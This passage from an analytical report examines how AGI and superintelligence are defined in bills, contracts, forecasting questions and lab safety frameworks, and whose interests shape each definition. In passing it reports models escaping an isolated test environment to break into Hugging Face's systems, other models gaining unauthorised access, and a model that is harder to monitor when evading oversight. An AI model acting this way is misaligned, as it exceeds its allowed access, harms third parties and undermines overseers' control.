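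Read literally, that standard is very low. If it means matching unskilled people, the ban would cover even the ChatGPT of 2023, which Morris and colleagues rated as at least equal to unskilled people. The sponsors plainly didn't intend that, and American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

The sponsors' own descriptions also differ. A press release the same day from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is harder than matching it. The sponsors had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also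 described the standard as exceeding human ability. The sponsors may have raised the standard, or the reporter may have paraphrased loosely. A machine only as good as a person would be illegal under "match" but legal under "exceed".

Such a ban would also reverse the usual incentive to announce AGI early. A chief executive who said a new model equalled humans at most work would be giving prosecutors evidence, so companies would have good reason to argue for the most demanding definition they could find. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, although several employees of AI companies have endorsed it.

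The British campaign group ControlAI tried to define superintelligence without comparing machines with people. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition could include a narrow system built for cyberwar and exclude one that is brilliant at mathematics. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law.

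Nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower the police, so the bill also covers "precursor skills" such as cyberattack, manipulation and acquiring money. Working to materially improve one of these skills could count as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. A prosecutor could apply this to Astra without deciding whether it was AGI, because OpenAI had said the model reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. The list also covers ordinary commercial aims. For example, Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 test, in which an AI had to turn $100,000 into $1 million, comes very close to measuring the ability to acquire money.

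Sobel also backed an amendment from the same campaign, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that would define superintelligence as AI able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". The bill doesn't include the last condition, so a system that threatened only Britain might meet the bill's definition but not the amendment's. A peer had already asked in January about plans to regulate superintelligence, and the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that its definition and feasibility were still under debate, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

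Sanders, Casar and ControlAI also want an international agreement to ban superintelligence. Every signatory would have to accept the same definition, and the ban's supporters in two countries have not yet agreed on one.

### Who lobbied for what

Most of the lobbying on record concerns which companies a law should cover, or whether states should be allowed to pass one. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators made changes. These positions were on the whole bill, so they don't show what each group thought of the 10^26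 threshold.

Anthropic's support for the law was probably less contrary to its interests than it looks. The law imposes duties on Anthropic, but the legislature noted that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore probably added little work for Anthropic, and it required competitors to do what Anthropic was already doing.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul asked for different definitions. In a December 2025 memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint doesn't fully explain the new revenue test, because the earlier threshold of $100 million in spending on computation was also specific. But revenue is easier to check, and companies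 would no longer have to apply different definitions in the two states. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as a narrower group of large developers.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in November that CCIA now wanted a single federal rulebook, after technology companies had lost fights over state laws in the US Senate and in Connecticut. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company that dislikes California's definition of a frontier model would gain much more from such a law than from persuading the state to raise its threshold.

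## Safety commitments that depend on AGI

Legislators mostly avoided the term AGI, but OpenAI had already based its best-known safety promise on it. In its 2018 Charter, the company wrote that it feared a late-stage race to AGI with no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, OpenAI cited this promise and its cap on investors' profits as ways of keeping its incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

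### Who decides when the promise is due?

OpenAI planned to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements" and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It appointed nobody to judge whether any of the conditions had been met, so in practice its own board would decide.

The Charter does not define "value-aligned". The term presumably refers to the Charter's other aims, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely and not concentrating power. Almost any laboratory can say it shares those aims, and OpenAI can doubt that a rival is sincere.

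"Safety-conscious" is somewhat easier to judge, because laboratories publish their safety policies and test results. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators. After that, OpenAI could hardly call Anthropic careless, though it could point out that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, mentioned that incident.

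OpenAI's Charter promise applies only if another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. Judging whether a project is close requires a forecast as well as the Charter's definition of AGI, which has its own difficulties. A blog post summarised in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* argued that the condition had already been met, because Altman was predicting AGI in about two years and OpenAI's models trailed Anthropic's and Google's on public leaderboards. Stan's *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI was claiming that Astra had overtaken Anthropic. If that was true, the promise no longer applied to Anthropic. If OpenAI adopted Greg Brockman's personal view that AGI had arrived, the promise would lapse, because no other project could get there first. This gives OpenAI a reason to claim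 AGI early, although there is no sign that it influenced Brockman.

Two honest laboratories could disagree about whether such a promise applies. In a hypothetical example, laboratory A has promised to stop competing with any rival that has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Its rival, laboratory B, needs two more breakthroughs, which are assumed to be independent. B gives each an 80 per cent chance of coming within two years, so it puts its chance of success at 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and concludes that A must stop competing. A gives each breakthrough a 60 per cent chance, so it puts B's chance of success at 36 per cent and keeps competing. Averaging the two forecasts gives 50 per cent, which is not better than even, so the promise would still not apply.

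Waiting would not settle the argument in time. If B failed, that would not prove its forecast wrong, because something with a 64 per cent chance of success fails more than a third of the time. If B succeeded, A would learn only after the race was over that the promise had been due. The laboratories could also agree on every forecast and still disagree about the promise if they defined AGI differently. For example, they might both give B a 70 per cent chance of matching a well-educated adult at most cognitive tasks, but only a 30 per cent chance of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

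Company A has an obvious interest in forecasting a low chance that its rival, company B, will reach AGI soon. A's own fundraising limits how low a forecast it can give. A company that tells investors it will have AGI in two years can't easily argue that a rival with similar models needs ten, though it can still argue that it is ahead.

Keeping the Charter's promise could also be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to compete, and Constantin reported that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver before laboratories coordinated on slowing down. Later that month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A signed agreement under the Charter would be much stronger evidence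 than public statements.

### Is the promise still in force?

On 26 April 2026, the day before the AGI clause ended, OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and does not mention the Charter or the promise. Altman comes closest to the promise when he writes that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is a much weaker commitment, because it has no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

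That probably goes too far. Six months earlier, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had allowed OpenAI to restructure on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new corporation to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. OpenAI can't end that agreement without the state's written consent. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition, that the corporation must use those principles.

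OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before approving a change to the corporation's mission or to who controls it, but the agreement does not require notice before OpenAI rewords the Charter. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original restructuring plan, said in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, that he would have liked some of the Charter to be in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, which is harder to change.

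Altman may have had a principled reason to drop the promise. He wants control of AI to be spread widely, and Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should have. Helping one laboratory reach AGI first would concentrate that control. But in the same statement of principles, Altman committed to being transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, and he did not explain what had happened to this promise.

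In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it had prepared to keep it. Nobody is known to have formally invoked the promise since. OpenAI has instead called for the whole industry to slow down (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), laboratories would need safeguards before each increase in capability.

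Such limits would apply to every laboratory that accepted them, so OpenAI would not have to give way to a rival. In the same statement, Altman and Brockman credited commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, whereas the Charter had treated competition near AGI as the danger. Someone would also have to measure how far a machine exceeded people, which is the same problem as defining AGI, but at a higher level of capability.

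### The nonprofit's powers over AGI

Before October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had full control of the for-profit business, and under the AGI clause its board could withhold AGI from Microsoft by declaring that OpenAI had achieved it. The restructuring that month removed most of this authority and left the nonprofit with narrower powers over safety.

| Matter | Before October 2025 | After the restructuring |
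|---|---|---|
| Deciding that AGI has arrived | The nonprofit's board | An expert panel had to verify OpenAI's declaration; since April 2026, no contract role |
| Controlling AGI once built | The nonprofit | The corporation may sell it, and Microsoft has rights through 2032 |
| Running the business | The nonprofit's board could direct it | The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them |
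| Safety decisions | Part of the nonprofit's general control | A nonprofit committee can halt a release |

Whitmer thought the loss of exclusive control over AGI was the worst part of the deal. He found it hard to see how the nonprofit could ensure that AGI was safe and benefited everyone after licensing it to a company it didn't control.

The powers that survived do not require anyone to decide what AGI is. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions or stop a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. However, the mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so the meaning of that phrase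 is open to dispute too.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has since provided some evidence, testifying at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it had staff of its own. Only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the corporation's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*.

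### Capability thresholds

The leading laboratories have also made safety commitments that name particular dangerous abilities. Each company tests its models for these abilities and promises to take set precautions if a model has one. The table gives an example from the 2025 version of each company's policy.

| Policy | Example of a threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Stop further development until suitable safeguards are specified |
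| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Tighter security, and a written case that the model's own goals do not make it too dangerous |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Giving significant help with high-impact cyberattacks | Tighter security, and a review of the remaining risk before general release |

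Anthropic's example is close to an economic definition of AGI, but it covers only one job at one company. Anthropic knows what its junior researchers do, so it has a much better chance of telling whether a machine can replace them than whether it can do "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's examples don't compare the model with a typical person.

The companies differ more in what they commit to do when a model reaches a threshold than in the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", applies while a model is in development, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do harm before anyone sells it. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

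### Astra's "Critical" rating

Fried reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to attack software, compared with 78.5 per cent for its predecessor. It also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

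Not For Private Gain states that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to stop developing any model that reached the Critical capability level. The framework set out no safeguards for models at that level because OpenAI had planned to add them before it had such a model. But OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI cited that incident and a preliminary finding that Astra might be Critical, and said it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It paused some training and testing, restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and released Astra on 3 September. Not For Private Gain wrote its review shortly before the launch, when OpenAI had confirmed the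 rating but had not yet updated the framework.

OpenAI therefore slowed down, but it does not seem to have stopped in the way the framework described. In its defence, stopping was meant to allow time to work out safeguards, and OpenAI did introduce some. It tested Astra in isolation, restricted the model's access to networks and strengthened the protection of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The public version refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, and OpenAI's safety systems can interrupt suspicious work. Only a small group of trusted testers gets the strongest cyber abilities. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI improvised these measures when it needed them, so nobody could compare them with a standard set in advance. Some of the safeguards also rely on monitoring, and OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its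 predecessor's when the model was trying to evade oversight.

The rating still mattered much more than Brockman's claim about AGI, made in the same week about the same model. The rating delayed a major product and restricted what most customers could do with it, while the AGI claim had no known legal or contractual effect. OpenAI made the judgement itself and bore the consequences, so the rating is fairly good evidence of candour, even if "Critical" also advertises the model's power to security customers. Not For Private Gain disputed only what OpenAI did after the rating.

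Other thresholds have also led to arguments over wording. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused it of omitting safeguards that the framework required for models with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. This question was much smaller than what AGI means, and OpenAI could fix the ambiguity by rewriting a sentence, but the company was still interpreting a rule it had to follow.

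### Changing the rules as models improve

A company can also avoid a threshold by changing it, or by changing what happens when a model crosses it. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The reasoning is sensible, since one company's precautions do little good if everyone can get the same ability elsewhere, but the revised rule means the least careful laboratory can lower the standard for the others.

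Anthropic's policy required stronger security for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025, the company narrowed that requirement to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stronger rules. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic did publish the change, and it applied the stronger rules as a precaution, before it was sure that the model was capable enough to require them.

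Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment causing alarm.

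Anthropic's new condition has the same weakness as OpenAI's Charter, because somebody must judge who is ahead. OpenAI promised to stop if it was behind, whereas Anthropic said it might slow down if it was ahead. If each company believed its rival was ahead, only OpenAI would have to stop. If each believed that it was ahead itself, as companies are more inclined to say in public, only Anthropic would have a reason to slow down.

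OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework omits the commitment to stop development at Critical and mostly covers models released to outsiders. It also says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside evaluators, while the older framework provides for them. OpenAI could reasonably answer that a document written to meet legal duties need not repeat every voluntary commitment. The older framework also remained in effect.

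California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so every company has a reason to promise less in that framework than in a voluntary document the state can't enforce. When Astra reached Critical three months later, the commitment to stop at that level was only in the voluntary document.

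## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to write a better trigger

In nearly every case so far, people with something to gain have argued over a definition, but they did not always choose the one that benefited them most. The last three columns of the table are for checking whether each party's interests influenced its definition.

| Party | Stake | Definition offered | Who decides | Changed with the stake? | Opposed stakes, opposed definitions? | Statement against interest? |
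|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists, 1904–1943 | Standing of a new discipline | One general factor, or several abilities | Whoever reports the scores | Unclear | No, their theories differed more than their stakes | Yes, from Boring and Thurstone |
| Harvard committee, 1968 | Crowded wards, supply of organs | Irreversible coma | Doctors, later state law | Unclear, respirators and transplants came together | Yes, in the later fight over the statute | Weak, it kept transplant doctors out of the decision |
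| WHO, 2009 | Preparedness; makers' contracts depended on its declaration | Spread of a new virus | Its Director-General | No, the revision began before the virus appeared | Partly, some governments wanted delay | None clear |
| OpenAI, Microsoft contract | Payments, control of AGI | Charter definition, then investors' profits | Its board, then a panel, then nobody | Yes, in private terms | Yes, in 2025 | Weak, it never declared AGI |
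| Microsoft | Rights and revenue that ended at AGI | Very fast growth; matching people at all tasks | As above | Partly, its scepticism is older than the contract | Yes, in 2025 | Weak, from the "Sparks" paper |
| Musk | Rivalry with OpenAI | Better than average people, or than the smartest | He asked a court | Yes, between complaint and interview | Yes, OpenAI set a stricter test | None clear |
| OpenAI's executives, September 2026 | Publicity, a share listing | None | Users | Partly, but the model had improved too | No, Altman and Brockman shared a stake and differed | Weak, Altman belittled the term |
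| Huang | Chip sales | Exams, then a $1 billion business, then none | Himself | No, his test changed but his stake did not | Partly, Marcus objected | None clear |
| Google DeepMind | Ratings of its own models | Levels, then ten faculties | Its researchers; it proposes auditors | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, it gave its own chatbots a low rating |
| Amodei | Sales of coding and research models | "Powerful AI" | Nobody | No change found | Not tested | Mixed, a high bar but an early date |
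| Meta | Apps and smart glasses | Three names for much the same goal | Nobody | Partly | Not tested | Yes, LeCun's doubts about language models |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mixed | Ten abilities of an educated adult | Examiners | No change found | No, authors with opposed stakes agreed | None clear |
| Marcus and Brundage | Reputation | Ten tasks | Judges both accept | No, the tasks are older than Astra | No, opponents chose one test | None clear |
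| Critics of the concept | Audience and funding | None, or narrower goals | The public, in some proposals | Unclear | No, Bengio and Narayanan agree | Weak, two work at Google |
| EU, California and New York | Rules they can enforce | None; they use computation and revenue | Regulators | Not tested | Lobbyists argued about coverage, not AGI | Weak, Anthropic's support |
| OpenAI, safety pledges | Freedom to compete and sell | Charter definition; "Critical" abilities | OpenAI | Partly, its new principles omit a promise | Not tested | Yes, it rated its own model Critical |

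A party's interest best predicts how it defines AGI when a payment or a legal right depends directly on the definition. In the column on changing stakes, only OpenAI's contract and Musk's lawsuit get a plain "yes", and lawyers write both kinds of document to secure a result. Interest also predicted which side Altman and Nadella each took in 2025, although their companies had disagreed about AGI before they had a contract.

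A party's interest predicts its position much less when the stake is publicity or reputation. Altman and Brockman stood to gain from the same launch but described AGI differently, and Marcus put his name to the same definition as people who campaign on the dangers of AI. People also disagree when no contract is involved. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected the writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 met at least OpenAI's definition of AGI. Neither is known to have had a financial stake in the answer.

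In several cases the evidence doesn't show whether a party's definition reflects its interests, its beliefs or progress in AI. DeepMind adopted an easier comparison group as its models improved. Legg and LeCun held their views before they founded companies around them. The technology barely changed in the nine days between Microsoft's new contract and its superintelligence team, but that timing is little evidence of what anyone there believed.

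The cases are also a biased sample. A dispute over a word attracts reporters and lawyers when money depends on it, so the table probably makes the parties' interests look more important than they are for the many definitions nobody has fought over.

### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a definition because its author profits from it is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Nadella's growth test suited Microsoft, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could have faked the result, which is an advantage no matter who proposed the test. The Harvard committee wanted to avoid controversy over organs, but we can't judge from that motive whether its tests identify patients who will never wake.

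Authors with nothing to gain can also write unreliable definitions. Chen and colleagues had no obvious financial stake in whether AGI had arrived, but a critic pointed out that they treated "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing.

A favourable verdict is weaker evidence when its author has an interest in the result. Suppose a company can choose among ten defensible definitions, and its new model has a 20 per cent chance of meeting each one. If those chances are independent, the model has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent, chance of meeting at least one. Real definitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower. But a company that chooses after seeing the results can often find a definition its model meets, and that definition may be sound. Fixing the definition before the test removes most of this advantage.

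### A procedure for judging claims of AGI

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones tries to assess a definition's quality separately from its author's interests. He rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria. A definition does well if independent testers could reproduce the result, if it requires breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing a system's performance, and if it specifies whether the system must act by itself or only answer prompts. It should also have a precise standard of comparison and keep old results comparable when the test changes. He doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose.

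A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can revise it. Aguilera Briones does not treat gaining from the verdict as proof of a motive. He also records each kind of interest separately, so that a scholar's attachment to a theory isn't equated with a contract.

The next table shows his ratings. The last column applies each approach to Brockman's claim about GPT-6 Astra, which came after the evidence behind those ratings.

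| Approach | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Charter definition | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided, without evidence on most jobs |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | At least "Emerging"; anything higher is uncertain |
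| Ten abilities of an educated adult | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Undecided, without a full set of scores |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Much closer than earlier models, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI |
| Refusing a single definition | Low | – | – | – | – | No verdict |

Brockman did not say which approach he was using. Fried reports that he told reporters the arrival of AGI "might be about this model", and Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". His claim came with no written definition, no outside check and no way to appeal, and he was president of the company selling the model he was certifying. The audit adds little to common sense when a claim has so little detail.

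Aguilera Briones's argument holds up better as a prediction. He argued that better evidence about what machines can do would not end the dispute by itself. He cited a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in the second version of Chollet's benchmark. A year later Astra did far better on the third version, and people still disagreed about whether it was AGI. But two of the verdicts are undecided because testers have not produced the necessary scores, so some of the disagreement about Astra comes from missing evidence that testers could supply in a few months.

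The procedure is more useful for comparing institutions. Aguilera Briones found that interested parties had written both the AGI clause and the laboratories' safety thresholds, but that the arrangements differed in other ways. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also certifies its own results, but it keeps a public log of changes to its policy and says it aims for independent review. The 2025 contract went further by having outside experts do the verification, but the public could not read the full contract or appeal.

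He is most concerned about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their clause when it stopped suiting them, but a government that has built an imported threshold into its own rules has no say in revisions to it. He cites nineteen Latin American countries that together produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive 1.12 per cent of its investment in AI. He wants each of them to be able to examine a foreign definition, contest it and refuse a revision, rather than write its own.

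Nobody has yet tested whether other assessors would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones also admits that his research programme would benefit if governments took up his ideas. He answers that he gains if people use his procedure, whatever it finds, just as an instrument maker gains from selling a meter, whatever it reads. That is mostly fair, though, as he concedes, he also has a stake in the conclusion that AGI claims cannot yet be settled.

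His most useful remark for anyone drafting a contract or a law is that he rated definitions only for reaching a public yes-or-no verdict. A definition for forecasting would need different qualities, and one meant to start safety precautions should tolerate false alarms.

### How credit-default committees decide

Financial markets already decide under pressure whether contested events have happened. A credit default swap works much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a "credit event" such as a default. Committees run by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, decide whether a credit event has occurred.

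Early in 2012 Greece passed a law that could force all its bondholders to accept losses, while the European Central Bank took steps to avoid losses on its own Greek bonds. Investors asked whether either move was a credit event. On 1 March ISDA (2012) announced its committee's unanimous decision that neither was. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the ruling left holders of a net $3.25 billion of swaps without a payout for the time being.

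There were reasons to be suspicious. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported that officials including Jean-Claude Trichet, a former president of the European Central Bank, had opposed any payout because they feared it would encourage traders to bet against failing countries. According to ForexLive, the committee was made up of hedge funds, large banks and investment houses, so firms were judging their own industry's contracts.

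Eight days later Greece used its new powers, and ISDA (2012) announced a second unanimous decision, that a credit event had now occurred. ISDA's *Greek Sovereign CDS Credit Event Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2012) explains that the contracts list events, such as a cut in interest or principal, that must result from a decline in the borrower's finances. Having the power to impose losses did not meet the definition, but forcing every bondholder to accept them did. Officials who opposed a payout would have wanted a "no" on both dates, so the written definition explains the two rulings better than political pressure does.

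If a committee can't reach a supermajority, outside experts decide. On the day of the first Greek ruling, ISDA wrote that outside experts had been needed only twice, and that the committees had handled dozens of credit events without a legal challenge. ISDA was defending its own system, but lawsuits over such large sums would have been hard to hide.

An AGI panel could copy the list of events, the supermajority and the outside experts, but the incentives would be harder to copy. A bank that buys protection on one country may sell it on another, so stretching a definition in its favor today could cost it money next year. OpenAI and Microsoft would each have been on the same side in every AGI dispute, and they would probably have needed only one ruling.

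### Forecasting questions about AGI

Forecasting sites have to settle questions about AGI in particular, though usually for points rather than money. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asked users of the site Metaculus to predict a date. Its criteria replaced the idea of general intelligence with a few tasks that a single system had to complete. The system had to pass a Turing test of the standard required for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam. It also had to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

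These tasks are far easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but they have become outdated. The SAT criterion requires that a system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more. A model capable of advanced mathematical research could therefore fail the criterion because of its training data.

The forecasts seem to reflect this. The typical predicted date was about 2050 in early 2020 and had moved up to January 2026 by the time The Decoder wrote about it. By October 2025 it had slipped to October 2027, despite great progress in AI, and in mid-2026 Metaculus showed September 2027. Many forecasters were probably predicting when a system would meet these particular criteria and when someone would bother to test one, though some may have become less optimistic about AI.

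Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the ruling "Ambiguous", probably because the contest had stopped running years before. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters and, as of December 2024, had closed without a ruling. Metaculus can leave an ambiguous question unscored, but a contract needs a rule for what happens if the test disappears, because one party will have the money while the other argues. Metaculus' stricter AGI question, copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, avoids the problem by describing the Turing test directly, as two hours of text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose the machine.

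Under the rules reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), Metaculus settles disputes over the 2020 question by giving one vote each to the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith. The rules also accept a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that it meets the criteria. This is a reasonable way to award points, but few companies would let one person choose two of the three judges, or let the developer supply the evidence, if billions of dollars depended on the answer.

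### Comparing the triggers

The AGI clause, the laws and the safety pledges used, or could have used, seven kinds of trigger in total. The table shows how clear each one is, how well it resists manipulation, what purpose it suits, and what happens when it goes wrong.

| Trigger | Clarity | Resistance to manipulation | Fit with the purpose | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party's declaration | High if formal | Low | Good only if the other party trusts the declarer | Falls mostly on the other party |
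| Expert panel | Depends on the written test | Fair if both sides choose members early | Good for events nobody can describe fully | Delay, then lawsuits |
| Financial figure | High | Fair, since companies can time or reclassify revenue | Good for payments, poor for safety | Mostly money, so the parties can cap it |
| Benchmark score | High if the settings are fixed | Low once companies train for the test | Good only for the ability it measures | Large if the score is out of date |
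| Compute threshold | High | Fair, but efficient training avoids it | A rough guide to which models need testing | Misses small, capable models and burdens weak, large ones |
| Capability threshold | Fair | Good with outside testers and secret tasks | Best for safety | Severe if a test misses a dangerous ability |
| Fixed date | Very high | Very high | Good for payments, unrelated to what AI can do | Small and known in advance |

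People can disagree about what counts as a declaration, even though it seems the clearest trigger because everyone can hear it. In June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* listed a contract on Polymarket, a betting site, that would pay out if OpenAI announced AGI by the end of the year. Traders put the chance at 12 per cent. Reasonable traders could disagree about whether Brockman's personal statement three months later counted as an announcement by OpenAI.

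Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a similar problem with a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that phrase might include missing a meeting because he was stuck in a lift. Betting sites settle thousands of questions a month, so some of them will involve ambiguities like this. Kalshi, another site, has a staff member with good judgement decide. That works when the sums are modest and the person deciding has no stake in the result.

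A financial trigger can change behaviour before anyone reaches it. Fletcher and Khan point out that the profit test in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract may have rewarded delay and vagueness about what the models could do. They also ask how AGI would "generate" the profit. If any income from the product counts, they argue, the test mostly measures how long Microsoft benefits, and a fixed date would do the same with fewer disputes.

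A trigger based on a benchmark score has to specify more than a percentage. If a contract had taken effect when a model scored 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have met the condition with OpenAI's adapter and missed it by a wide margin with the standard software. ARC Prize reports that the standard run cost $26,000, so the contract would have to specify a budget, as well as the version of the test and who runs it.

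The cost of error determines how sure the parties should be before they act. Let *p* be the probability that the event has really occurred. Acting makes sense when the expected cost of missing it, *p* × (cost of a miss), is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). The two are equal when

*p* = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

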